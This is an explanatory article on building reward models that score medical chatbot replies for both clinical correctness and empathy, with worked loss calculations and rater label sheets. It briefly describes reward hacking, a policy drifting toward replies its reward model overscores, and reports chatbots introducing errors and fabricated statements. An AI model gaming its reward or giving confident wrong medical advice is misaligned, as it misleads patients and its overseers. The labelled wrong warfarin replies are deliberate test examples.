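# Reward models that score clinical correctness and empathy together

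## What a reward model is and why medical chatbots are trained on one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and a reply and returns a single number rating how good the reply is. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use its scores to train a second model, the chatbot. If the chatbot will answer patients, the score has to cover both clinical correctness and expressed empathy. Clinical correctness means that the reply's claims are true, its advice is safe and it leaves out nothing the patient needs. Expressed empathy means that the text acknowledges and responds to a person's feelings and situation, whether or not the model feels anything.

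A reply can be clinically correct without being empathetic, and the reverse. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, writes that back pain has kept her awake for three nights and asks whether she can take ibuprofen until the weekend. One reply reads: "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist about alternatives." Another reads: "I'm so sorry, three nights without sleep would wear anyone down. A few days of ibuprofen is fine, just take it with food." The first reply is correct but curt, while the second is warm but could put her in hospital. A good reply would combine the second's sympathy with the first's advice. Someone choosing the better of these two, however, must weigh tone against advice, and a reward model trained on thousands of such choices will tend to reproduce the weighting people used to make them.

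### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the result as an objective mismatch, because the model has learned the statistics of text while its user wants help with something. For many goals, nobody can write a formula. Their example is humour, and a reply that makes a frightened patient feel heard is no easier to define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the goal from people's judgements instead. RLHF first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later applied it to language models.

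*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applies the whole standard sequence to medical dialogue. Its contribution is to add noise during training, which limits how much any one patient's record can influence the model. The sequence begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies, here physicians' answers from a public collection of medical conversations. Imitation teaches the model the style and usual content of these answers but not which features made an answer good, so a model that imitates terse physicians will be terse.

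The next step supplies that information through preference pairs, each of which consists of two replies to the same question, with one marked as better, usually by people. To save clinicians' time, Bhujel always treated the physician's reply as the better one and generated the worse one with a Llama model prompted to answer as a non-expert and avoid detailed diagnosis. This yielded between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs. The method assumes that the physician wrote the better reply, which is plausible when the other reply is deliberately vague but much less so when it comes from a good chatbot.

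Developers then fit the reward model to the pairs. The usual method borrows a formula from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. If r_w is the score of the winning reply and r_l the score of the losing one, the formula gives the probability that a person would pick the winner as σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for the pair is

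−log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the reward model scores the correct warfarin reply 1.2 points above the kind but dangerous one, and the human marker also chose the correct reply. The formula gives a probability of 0.77 and a loss of 0.26. If the marker had chosen the dangerous reply, the same scores would give that choice a probability of 0.23 and a loss of 1.46. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, so the pairs it ranks against the human choice affect the adjustment most, while those it already ranks well have little effect.

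Two properties of this loss matter for medicine. First, it depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every reply's score leaves the loss unchanged, so no particular score means "safe". Second, the loss does not include the marker's reasons. A mark in favour of the correct reply does not show whether the marker noticed the drug interaction or just liked short answers. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that RLHF also assumes that a numerical function can represent what the user wants, and that a neural network can approximate that function. The first assumption is a strong one when the score covers both correctness and empathy, because a single number implies some way of weighing a kind sentence against a wrong dose.

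In the last step the chatbot, which the literature calls the policy, writes replies to a stream of questions. The reward model scores each reply, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, usually the SFT model. It is the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of how much more probable each reply has become. If the policy now produces some reply twenty times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β set at 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward for that reply by 0.3 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. It was trained on a limited number of pairs, and Chaudhari and colleagues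 warn that it can assign inaccurate scores to inputs unlike them. Without the penalty, the policy will drift toward replies that the reward model scores too highly, which is known as reward hacking. A very large β prevents this drift, but then the policy learns little from the scores.

Most of this training uses one of two reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares the reward for a reply with the reward that a separate value network predicted, and raises the probability of replies that exceed the prediction. It also limits how much the policy can change in one round of updates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value network. The policy generates several replies to the same question, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average, making replies above the average more likely and those below it less likely. A third approach,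 direct preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

The word "critic" can refer to two different networks. In reinforcement learning textbooks, it means the value network, which predicts how much reward the policy will earn and keeps changing as the policy changes. Bhujel uses it in that sense when he describes applying privacy noise to the "actor and critic" of PPO. His reward model is a separate network, trained beforehand on the preference pairs and then held fixed. A reward model can also be called a critic because it scores finished replies, and from here on "critic" refers only to the reward model.

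### ChatGPT against physicians in 2023

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) drew wide attention to quality and empathy together. The researchers randomly selected 195 questions that physicians had answered in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. That December, in ChatGPT's first month, they pasted the questions into fresh ChatGPT sessions, which then ran GPT-3.5. They removed phrases that would identify the chatbot, shuffled the order of the answers and had three health professionals from a team of five assess each pair.

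The raters preferred the chatbot's reply to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the quality of information at an average of 4.13 for the chatbot and 3.26 for the physicians. For empathy, the chatbot averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15. About 45% of the chatbot's replies averaged 4 or more for empathy, compared with fewer than 5% of the physicians'.

In one published example, a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician just listed warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The raters scored this reply higher than the chatbot's for quality (4.67 against 4.33) but lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all three preferred the chatbot's. As a preference pair, these replies would teach a reward model to favor the one rated lower for quality. This is one of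 195 cases, and across all of them the chatbot's quality and empathy scores correlated only weakly (0.32, against 0.59 for the physicians).

The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Length explains part of the preference but probably not all of it, because the raters still chose the chatbot 62% of the time against the longest quarter of physicians' replies. The raters were co-authors of the paper, and none of them was the patient who had asked. Nobody had validated the two scales, and nobody checked the replies separately for false statements, although accuracy was meant to count towards the quality rating. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* adds that the length and manner of the chatbot's replies may have revealed to some raters which replies it had written. The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers without seeing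 their medical records. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT's replies made a better impression on clinicians than those of forum volunteers, but weak evidence about correctness.

### What later comparisons found

Chatbots' advantage in empathy has mostly held up. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024. At least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, which they translate as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, arrived at 1.02 from four studies. The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems because both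 include the 2023 forum study. Results in the larger review also vary so much that its average predicts little about any one clinic, and 14 of its 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated methods.

None of those 15 studies had the person who asked the question rate the answer. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, came closer by asking 1,454 members of the public to imagine being the patient in 65 of the original forum exchanges. They also rated the chatbot higher, by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.50 points when clinicians did the rating. The researchers also varied who readers believed had written the replies. Chatbot replies averaged 3.65 for empathy when readers thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences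 for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found the same two opposing effects among 1,455 respondents, nearly all of them past or current patients of Duke University's health system. Respondents were more satisfied with AI drafts by 0.30 points out of five, but less satisfied by 0.13 points when a message carried an AI label instead of a clinician's. Physicians had checked those drafts for accuracy beforehand, so the survey measured manner with correctness held roughly constant.

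Lay readers' satisfaction is a poor guide to what clinicians think of a reply. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues at Stanford (2024) compared AI and clinician replies to 59 real messages from patients' records. Lay readers gave the AI replies 3.96 out of five for satisfaction and the clinicians' replies 3.05. The lay readers were most satisfied with the AI's answers on cardiology, whereas the clinicians on the rating panel gave their highest marks for information and empathy to the answers on endocrinology.

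How well a chatbot compares with humans on correctness depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that health professionals had sent to a hospital's drug information centre, where a senior physician approves every answer. All three blinded evaluators rated the physicians' information higher than GPT-3.5's and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's replies. The same generation of model had beaten the Reddit volunteers. The hospital questions were harder and more specific, which partly explains the different result, but the volunteers' 52-word forum posts were also an undemanding standard.

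Newer models do better, but the problem remains. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors compared replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those from Reddit users tagged as physicians, and marked the physicians down significantly more often on every criterion except the use of references. The margin was smaller in a tougher comparison, *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), in which 16 physicians scored replies to 85 cases without knowing who had written them. The AI system averaged 2.45 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 2.28 for the physicians, but several AI replies scored lower than the physician's reply to the same case.

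Average scores can also hide what kinds of mistakes a model makes. Researchers at Dartmouth drew on more than 146,000 patient portal conversations and had six models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, draft replies to real messages. According to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), the drafts could be more compassionate than the doctors' own messages. But the drafts also introduced errors, gave a diagnosis where a clinician would have asked when the pain began, and suggested treatment too readily. Some of the participating physicians said they did not want to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a similar response at hospitals that have tried such drafts in daily work, with low uptake and clinicians editing nearly every draft before sending it.

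Evidence from patients about their own care is only starting to appear. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a trial in which 98 patients used Google's medical chatbot AMIE around an urgent appointment in 2025. They rated it highly for listening and for putting them at ease. The clinicians watching never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they flagged one fabricated statement and stepped in to clarify five cases. No clinician wrote competing replies, so the trial does not show whether AMIE or a clinician would have done better.

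Sarah Preum, one of the leaders of the Dartmouth study, calls empathy a "low hanging fruit" for language models. If she is right, a critic that mainly rewards warmth would improve what these models already do well without fixing the missed questions and hasty diagnoses. It is harder to build a critic that gives the ibuprofen reply a low score however kindly it opens, and that can still tell a considerate, correct answer from a curt but correct one.

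## Writing the scoring rules and collecting the human labels

The simplest way to label medical replies is to show raters two of them and ask which is better. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much different errors affect overall judgments like this. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of model outputs from 1 to 5, and another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how far each error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while false statements lowered it much less. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the exact weights won't carry over to medicine. But false statements probably mattered less because checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal, which is also true of medical replies. A team that wants its reward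 model to notice wrong doses therefore has to ask raters about them separately.

### Questions about empathy

Raters who are asked "How empathetic is this reply?" must each decide what empathy is. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) replaces that question with three items that raters can point to in the text. The framework, called EPITOME, came out of work on peer-support posts from the TalkLife network and Reddit. Raters score each item 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. The examples below all answer a post that reads "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

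| Item | What the rater looks for | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern for the person | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | An understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | An attempt to find out more about those feelings and experiences | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

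A reply that contains only advice or facts scores 0 on all three, so the curt warfarin reply would get no points here despite being correct. Raters also highlight the words that justify each score, which helps a supervisor see why two raters disagree.

EPITOME does not measure whether a reply does harm. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second set of questions, Lend an Ear, that does. Raters score six items from 1 to 5. Three are merits: validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding. The other three are faults: dismissing their emotions, giving unsolicited advice, and shifting the focus to oneself. In one conversation a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." Experts marked this as dismissive because it treats a particular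 misfortune as something that happens to everybody, but one crowdworker marked it as validation.

The two frameworks can conflict. EPITOME gives full marks for interpretation to a supporter who describes having anxiety attacks too, but Lend an Ear could penalise the same sentence for shifting the focus to the supporter. The penalty is clearly right for a chatbot, because its claim to have anxiety attacks would be false.

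The item on unsolicited advice needs more adjustment, because most people who write to a medical chatbot are asking for advice, and they sometimes need warnings they didn't ask for. On a medical label sheet, this item should exclude safety information and cover only extras such as "try not to dwell on it."

Asking many more questions about feelings adds little information. Kumar and colleagues also tried a framework with nine items, including whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted and seen. Experts' answers to eight of the nine overlapped so much that those items were nearly redundant.

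### When a health question calls for empathy

Both frameworks are meant for conversations in which one person describes a personal difficulty and the other tries to support them. Many health questions are not like that, and commiserating with someone who only wants to know what Tylenol is for will seem odd. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, therefore had raters judge the patient's question before anyone had answered it. They kept two of EPITOME's items, emotional reactions and interpretations, and left out explorations because in a single exchange the doctor must first decide whether the message needs any acknowledgement.

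After reading 300 real questions, the researchers decided that a question calls for an emotional reaction when the patient states a strong emotion, implies one, describes symptoms of a life-threatening or chronic illness, or is writing about someone close, such as a child. It calls for interpretation when the patient expresses or implies a feeling, faces difficult circumstances (such as money trouble), is distressed by uncertainty about their health, or has symptoms that disrupt daily life. Factual questions, routine management, neutral descriptions of symptoms and hypothetical cases call for neither. In the researchers' sample replies, a parent whose son has had headaches for a week gets a sentence about how worrying that must be, while a patient with a lingering feeling in the throat after tonsillitis gets only the explanation and advice.

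Two annotators in Pakistan, neither with clinical training, practised on 200 questions and met after each of three rounds to settle differences. They then worked separately through 1,296 questions from two medical consultation sites. They agreed on 76% of the questions when judging emotional reactions and on 69% when judging interpretations. However, when judging emotional reactions, one annotator labelled 32% of the questions as purely factual and the other labelled only 3% that way. The guidelines may partly explain this difference. They give "I have swelling in my ankle after a long walk. Should I be concerned?" as an example of a neutral question, but "I am wondering if I should see a doctor" as an example of distressing uncertainty.

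The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on the questions where both annotators agreed. On held-out questions it matched them 92% of the time for emotional reactions and 87% for interpretations. These figures overstate the model's accuracy because the test left out every question the annotators had disputed. A rule that always called for empathy would have been right only 52% and 53% of the time, so by these annotators' standards, a chatbot that sympathises with everyone does so needlessly in about half of the cases where they agreed.

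GPT-4o labelled the same questions and marked empathy as applicable more often. In 100 cases, it labelled a question as calling for an emotional reaction because of serious symptoms, and the annotators did not. One of the researchers reviewed 25 of these and agreed with GPT-4o's label in 40%, including a case where the annotators had missed how serious a patient's complications after a liver transplant were. In another 44%, the model had given too much weight to vivid but minor complaints, such as a numb lip after dental trouble. Deciding whether empathy applies therefore depends partly on medical knowledge, and a lay rater needs a clinician's note on how serious the condition is. The researchers also suspect that GPT-4o's labels reflect Western assumptions about what deserves sympathy, though two annotators are too few to show that.

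The woman on warfarin states no emotion, but pain has kept her awake for three nights and is disrupting her life, so interpretation applies. Raters should make this judgement from her question alone, because reading a kind reply first may lead them to decide that kindness was called for.

### Questions about correctness

A reply can be clinically incorrect in several ways, which can occur separately. A false claim contradicts the evidence, such as "ibuprofen doesn't interact with warfarin." Unsafe advice can consist entirely of true statements. Ibuprofen relieves back pain, but telling that to a patient on warfarin without mentioning the interaction could put her in hospital. An omission can be just as dangerous, even if everything in the reply is true. If the chatbot rules out only ibuprofen, she may take naproxen or aspirin, which carry the same risk. Misplaced confidence means stating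 a claim more firmly than the evidence justifies. "You've pulled a muscle" might be true, but the chatbot can't be sure of it when nobody has examined her.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians read three chatbots' replies to 30 posts from r/AskDocs and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on medical accuracy, completeness, potential harm and whether it conveyed the right urgency. They also marked whether each reply contained invented facts. Scoring harm separately is useful because an error count gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose. Ten lay participants rated the same replies, but only on ease of understanding, trust and whether they could act on the advice.

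The scoring rules should include a separate item for misplaced confidence because it also distorts the other scores, and some raters will reward it if they aren't asked to look for it. Hosking and colleagues had models write some outputs assertively and others hesitantly, then checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers missed more false statements in the assertive outputs. They also tended to give assertive outputs higher scores for overall quality (correlation 0.68).

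### Rankings, ratings and ties

One way to keep a single verdict is to tell raters which quality comes first. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Zhongjing*, did this for a Chinese medical model. Physicians and medical postgraduates ranked the model's replies to each question using nine criteria in a fixed order, from accuracy and safety at the top to a warm tone at the bottom. If two criteria conflicted, the higher one took priority. If two annotators disagreed, a third expert decided. Ranking four replies to a question yields six preference pairs.

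Under this rule, the correct but curt warfarin reply ranks above the kind but dangerous one. But a critic trained on such rankings gets no signal that the losing reply was kinder. Taken literally, the rule also lets a slight gain in clarity outweigh any amount of warmth. Separate labels for correctness and empathy take longer to collect, but they preserve both judgments, and a team can still apply a priority rule afterwards.

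Raters can give those labels as scores or as choices between two replies. Choices fit the standard training loss directly, and many people find it easier to say which of two replies is kinder than to decide whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4. But when both replies are dangerous, raters still have to pick one, and the data doesn't record that both were dangerous. As a compromise based on earlier research into rater agreement, Hosking and colleagues showed raters two outputs side by side and had them score each one separately. A team can later turn such scores into preference pairs, but the reverse isn't possible.

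If raters choose between two replies, they should be allowed to call a tie. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) used two language models, Qwen3 and LLaMA3, to judge which reply was more empathetic. The models gave similar rankings when comparing physicians' replies with AI-written ones but disagreed more when both replies were AI-written. Qwen3 declared more ties, and people who checked those cases found the replies very similar in empathy. A rater who can't call a tie has to guess when two replies seem equal, and the critic then trains on the guess as though it were a preference.

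### Who should mark which quality

Clinicians should judge correctness, since a lay reader can't tell when a plausible sentence about warfarin is false. It is less obvious who should judge empathy. Randhawa and colleagues deliberately chose lay annotators, arguing that patients are the ones who will feel the empathy or its absence. They cite research in which clinicians missed 70–90% of the chances patients gave them to respond with empathy.

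Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers were more generous than experts in communication, giving higher average marks on 18 of 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. But where the researchers also had ratings from the people who had sought support, those ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts' on six of nine questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers and support seekers may both simply have been polite.

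The experts and the support-seekers were probably judging different things. Trained raters can better judge whether a reply contains an interpretation or dismisses a feeling, while patients can better judge whether it would make them feel understood. A label sheet can include both judgments, as long as teams don't average them into one number. Recruiting patients is feasible. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which Armbruster and colleagues (2024) had 64 patients rate answers to 100 real questions without telling them who had written each one. Teams should hide the source from every rater, because Ruben and colleagues found that people rate a reply as less empathetic when they believe an AI wrote it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies of emotional support,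 with 6,282 participants in total, that support this finding.

Raters also need practice. Sharma and colleagues trained eight freelancers by phone for 30 minutes to an hour each, and gave them feedback on 50 to 100 posts before the actual labeling began.

### What caregivers say they want and what satisfies them

It may be simpler to ask patients how satisfied they are with a reply and let them decide how much each quality matters. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes into such a rating. The study surveyed 191 American caregivers about questions on common childhood infections. Before seeing any replies, the caregivers rated the importance of eight qualities, with no more than three at the same level. Each then read six GPT-4o replies, two to each of three questions, in styles that ranged from brief to openly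 empathetic. They rated their satisfaction with every reply overall and on each quality, giving 1,146 evaluations.

| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Odds ratio for overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 |
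| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (no clear effect) |

An odds ratio measures how much the odds of higher overall satisfaction change when a caregiver rates one quality a point higher and the other seven stay the same. If the chance of higher satisfaction starts at 50%, an extra point for usefulness is associated with a 72% chance, and an extra point for empathy with a 60% chance. More than 80% of caregivers had called accuracy highly important, and nearly half had put empathy in the bottom two levels of importance. But accuracy and empathy differed much less in their effects on satisfaction, and the margins of error overlap.

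The survey shows that a satisfaction score from lay raters mostly reflects whether the reply looked useful and thorough, so such a score can't replace a clinician's check. It doesn't show that patients care little about the truth, because "accuracy" meant how correct a reply seemed, and the researchers had deliberately dropped every quality that takes medical expertise to judge.

Caregivers disagreed about empathy more than about any other quality. Their comments criticized replies for being too cold 77 times and for being too empathetic 37 times. Eighteen participants rejected any show of empathy from an AI, and some of them said it made them doubt the information. A scale on which more empathy always scores higher can't record that a reply has too much. Lay raters should be able to mark a reply as having too little, too much or about the right amount of empathy for the question, and the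 spread of their answers is worth keeping.

### Testing whether tone colours the marks for accuracy

Asking about correctness and empathy separately doesn't guarantee separate judgements, because a clinician who likes the way a reply opens may read the dosage less critically. In *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, Sorin and Klang (2026) raised a similar worry about a decision-support system that predicts cannabis intoxication. Users had found a version that adapted to their emotions more trustworthy than a plain one, although both used the same predictions. The study had not varied whether the advice was right, so users might also have put more trust in wrong advice. Sorin and Klang proposed comparing correct and wrong advice in empathic and neutral language, with the clinical content held constant. In *Authors’ Reply*, the system's developers, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), agreed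 that their data could neither show nor rule out the effect, and suggested testing people with different levels of clinical expertise.

Sorin and Klang had users' decisions in mind, but the same two-by-two design works on raters. The two warfarin replies from the previous section fill only two of its four cells, correct and neutral, and wrong and empathic. If raters prefer the second, nobody can tell whether they missed the error or saw it and forgave it. With all four versions, tone and correctness vary independently:

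| | Neutral | Empathic |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Your question is about taking ibuprofen and warfarin together. The answer covers pain relief for the next few days, up to and including the weekend. Don't take ibuprofen while you're on warfarin, because the two together can cause serious bleeding. | I'm sad to hear you've had three nights like that. You must be exhausted, and it makes sense that you want relief before the weekend. Don't take ibuprofen while you're on warfarin, because the two together can cause serious bleeding. |
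| **Wrong** | Your question is about taking ibuprofen and warfarin together. The answer covers pain relief for the next few days, up to and including the weekend. Ibuprofen is fine while you're on warfarin, because a short course won't cause serious bleeding. | I'm sad to hear you've had three nights like that. You must be exhausted, and it makes sense that you want relief before the weekend. Ibuprofen is fine while you're on warfarin, because a short course won't cause serious bleeding. |

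All four replies end the same way: "Paracetamol is another option, but check the dose with your pharmacist, because regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. Don't switch to aspirin or naproxen. Call your doctor today about the pain, and get emergency help if your legs go weak or numb, you lose control of your bladder or you pass black stools."

Both openings have 25 words, so length can't explain a difference between them. The empathic one endorses her wish for relief without endorsing ibuprofen. Writing it takes care because comforting phrases can include medical claims. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* describes a similar pair of conditions, in which the neutral replies kept the medical information and left out only the emotional language. But one of its examples of reassurance, "This is quite common," is also a claim about the patient's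 condition.

The label sheet below shows the marks the four replies should receive. Clinicians fill in the correctness items, and trained raters fill in the empathy items. Patients or other lay readers answer the last two items.

| Item and possible marks | Correct, neutral | Correct, empathic | Wrong, neutral | Wrong, empathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | | | | |
| False claim (yes/no, highlight it) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
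| Harm if the patient follows the advice (none/some/severe) | None | None | Severe | Severe |
| Something she needs is missing (yes/no, name it) | No | No | No | No |
| More certain than the evidence allows (yes/no) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Urgency (too low/right/too high) | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| **Empathy** | | | | |
| Emotional reaction (0–2, highlight it) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Interpretation (0–2, highlight it) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
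| Exploration (0–2, highlight it) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismisses her feelings (yes/no) | No | No | No | No |
| Unsolicited advice, apart from safety information (yes/no) | No | No | No | No |
| Turns to the writer's own experience (yes/no) | No | No | No | No |
| **Lay readers' view** | | | | |
| Amount of empathy (too little/right/too much) | Too little | Right | Too little | Right |
| Clear what to do next (yes/no) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

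The lay readers' answers about the amount of empathy are only a guess, given how much the caregivers differed. The correctness marks should not change with tone. Suppose 90 of 100 clinicians flag the false claim in the neutral reply, but only 78 flag it in the empathic one. Their marks on the correct replies would help explain the drop. If clinicians also wrongly flag correct advice less often when it comes with sympathy, the tone has probably made them more lenient about everything. If those false alarms stay the same, the warmth has made a real error harder to notice. Sorin and Klang also raise the possibility that empathic language improves understanding, in which case clinicians would catch more errors in the empathic version and raise fewer false alarms.

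The same grid can also be used to check that empathy marks don't fall just because the advice is wrong. Hosking and colleagues saw a related effect when they gave crowdworkers outputs written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated these outputs as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have found other faults in an output once they had decided it was bad.

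Each rater should see only one of the four versions of an answer, because anyone who reads two will notice the swapped sentence. If four groups of raters rotate through the versions across many questions, every rater still sees all four combinations. The errors should also vary. Most clinicians know the risk of combining ibuprofen with warfarin and will catch that mistake in any tone, so a missing warning or a slightly wrong dose is a harder test.

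If tone turns out to affect the accuracy scores, clearer instructions and more practice may help. A stricter remedy is to remove purely sympathetic sentences before clinicians see the reply, and have other raters score the full text for empathy. Any reassurance about risk has to stay in the clinicians' version, because a sentence like "I'm sure it's nothing serious" makes a clinical judgment that they need to check.

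## Training the critic on two qualities

A team that has separate marks for correctness and empathy still has to decide how many scores its critic should return and what should produce them. These choices affect cost and whether anyone can later find out why a reply scored well. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What it needs | What it costs | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for overall preference | One choice or ranking for each set of replies | The least labelling, and one network to run | How much of the score comes from accuracy and how much from tone |
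| One network with two outputs | Separate labels for each quality, though not on every reply | More labelling, but still one network to run | Whether one output partly tracks the other quality |
| Two separate reward models | Separate labels, which can come from different people and different replies | Two networks to train, store and run | Whether skewed data has taught one model the other quality |
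| A language model with written criteria (an LLM judge) | A prompt, and human marks to check the scores against | No labels for training, but a written assessment of every reply | Whether the model applies the criteria as a clinician would |

### One score for overall preference

Yang and colleagues designed Zhongjing's critic to output a single score. They started from their medical language model before supervised fine-tuning, because they thought the fine-tuned version's chat abilities might interfere with scoring. They added one linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a question and reply into a number. Six annotators ranked 20,000 model-written sentences under the accuracy-first rules. Half of the material came from the model's training dialogues and half from elsewhere, so that the critic would also learn from out-of-distribution questions. Training the critic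 took five hours, and the PPO training that followed took 46.

Where all four replies to a question were wrong, Yang and colleagues rewrote them by hand as admissions that the model didn't know.

Adding RLHF to Zhongjing mainly made its replies safer and longer. Professionalism and fluency, the group of criteria that includes warm tone, improved less. But the ranking rules also required annotators to treat cold or overly brief language as unacceptable. The extra length could therefore come from fuller medical advice, friendlier phrasing or both, and a critic that returns one number can't show which.

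More rankings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the information is missing from the label itself. Suppose raters compare replies A and B by adding up two differences. Let ΔC be how much more correct A is, ΔE how much more empathetic it is, and a and b the weights that raters give to each. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(raters choose A) = σ(a × ΔC + b × ΔE)

Suppose A is two points more correct than B but one point less empathetic, and 73% of raters choose A. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the weights on correctness (a) and empathy (b) must satisfy 2a − b = 1, which infinitely many pairs of weights do. The table lists three of these pairs and what each predicts for a second comparison, in which A is only one point more correct than B and two points less empathetic.

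| Weight on correctness (a) | Weight on empathy (b) | Raters choosing A, first pair | Raters choosing A, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 73% | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 73% | 2% |

A statistician could work out a and b from many varied pairs only if ΔC and ΔE were measured for each pair, and overall preferences don't include those measurements. The critic learns only the total, and shifting any amount from the correctness term to the empathy term leaves both the total and the training loss unchanged.

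The problem gets worse when accuracy and kindness are correlated in the training data. If the more accurate reply is also the kinder one in every pair, a critic that rewards only kindness will rank every pair correctly. It will fail on the warfarin replies, where the kinder one is dangerous.

### One network with two outputs

Separate labels make it possible to keep the two judgements apart inside one network. The network reads the question and reply once, and two linear layers, usually called heads, each turn the result into a score. Call the correctness score r_C and the empathy score r_E. For a pair of replies A and B, the loss is

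−log σ(s_C × [r_C(A) − r_C(B)]) − λ × log σ(s_E × [r_E(A) − r_E(B)])

Here s_C is +1 if the clinicians judged A more correct and −1 if they judged B more correct, and s_E is defined the same way from the empathy raters' choice. If the raters called a tie on one quality or never judged it, the team leaves out the term for that quality. Since a pair doesn't need both labels, clinicians can label a few thousand pairs while lay raters label many more.

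In the original pair of warfarin replies, A is correct but curt and B is kind but dangerous. The clinicians choose A and the empathy raters choose B, so s_C is +1 and s_E is −1. If the correctness head gives A 1.5 and B −0.5, and the empathy head gives A −0.4 and B 0.8, then with λ set to 1 the correctness term is 0.13, the empathy term is 0.26 and the total loss is 0.39. The opposite labels don't conflict because each one trains its own head, whereas with a single score they would push the same number in opposite directions.

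The factor λ controls how strongly the empathy labels shape the shared part of the network. The weight given to empathy when the scores later train the policy is a separate decision.

A different loss may suit correctness better, because scores fitted to pairs have no fixed zero. If clinicians have marked each reply for false claims, the correctness head can be trained to predict that yes-or-no mark. An output of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that a clinician would find a false claim, so a team can set a cut-off.

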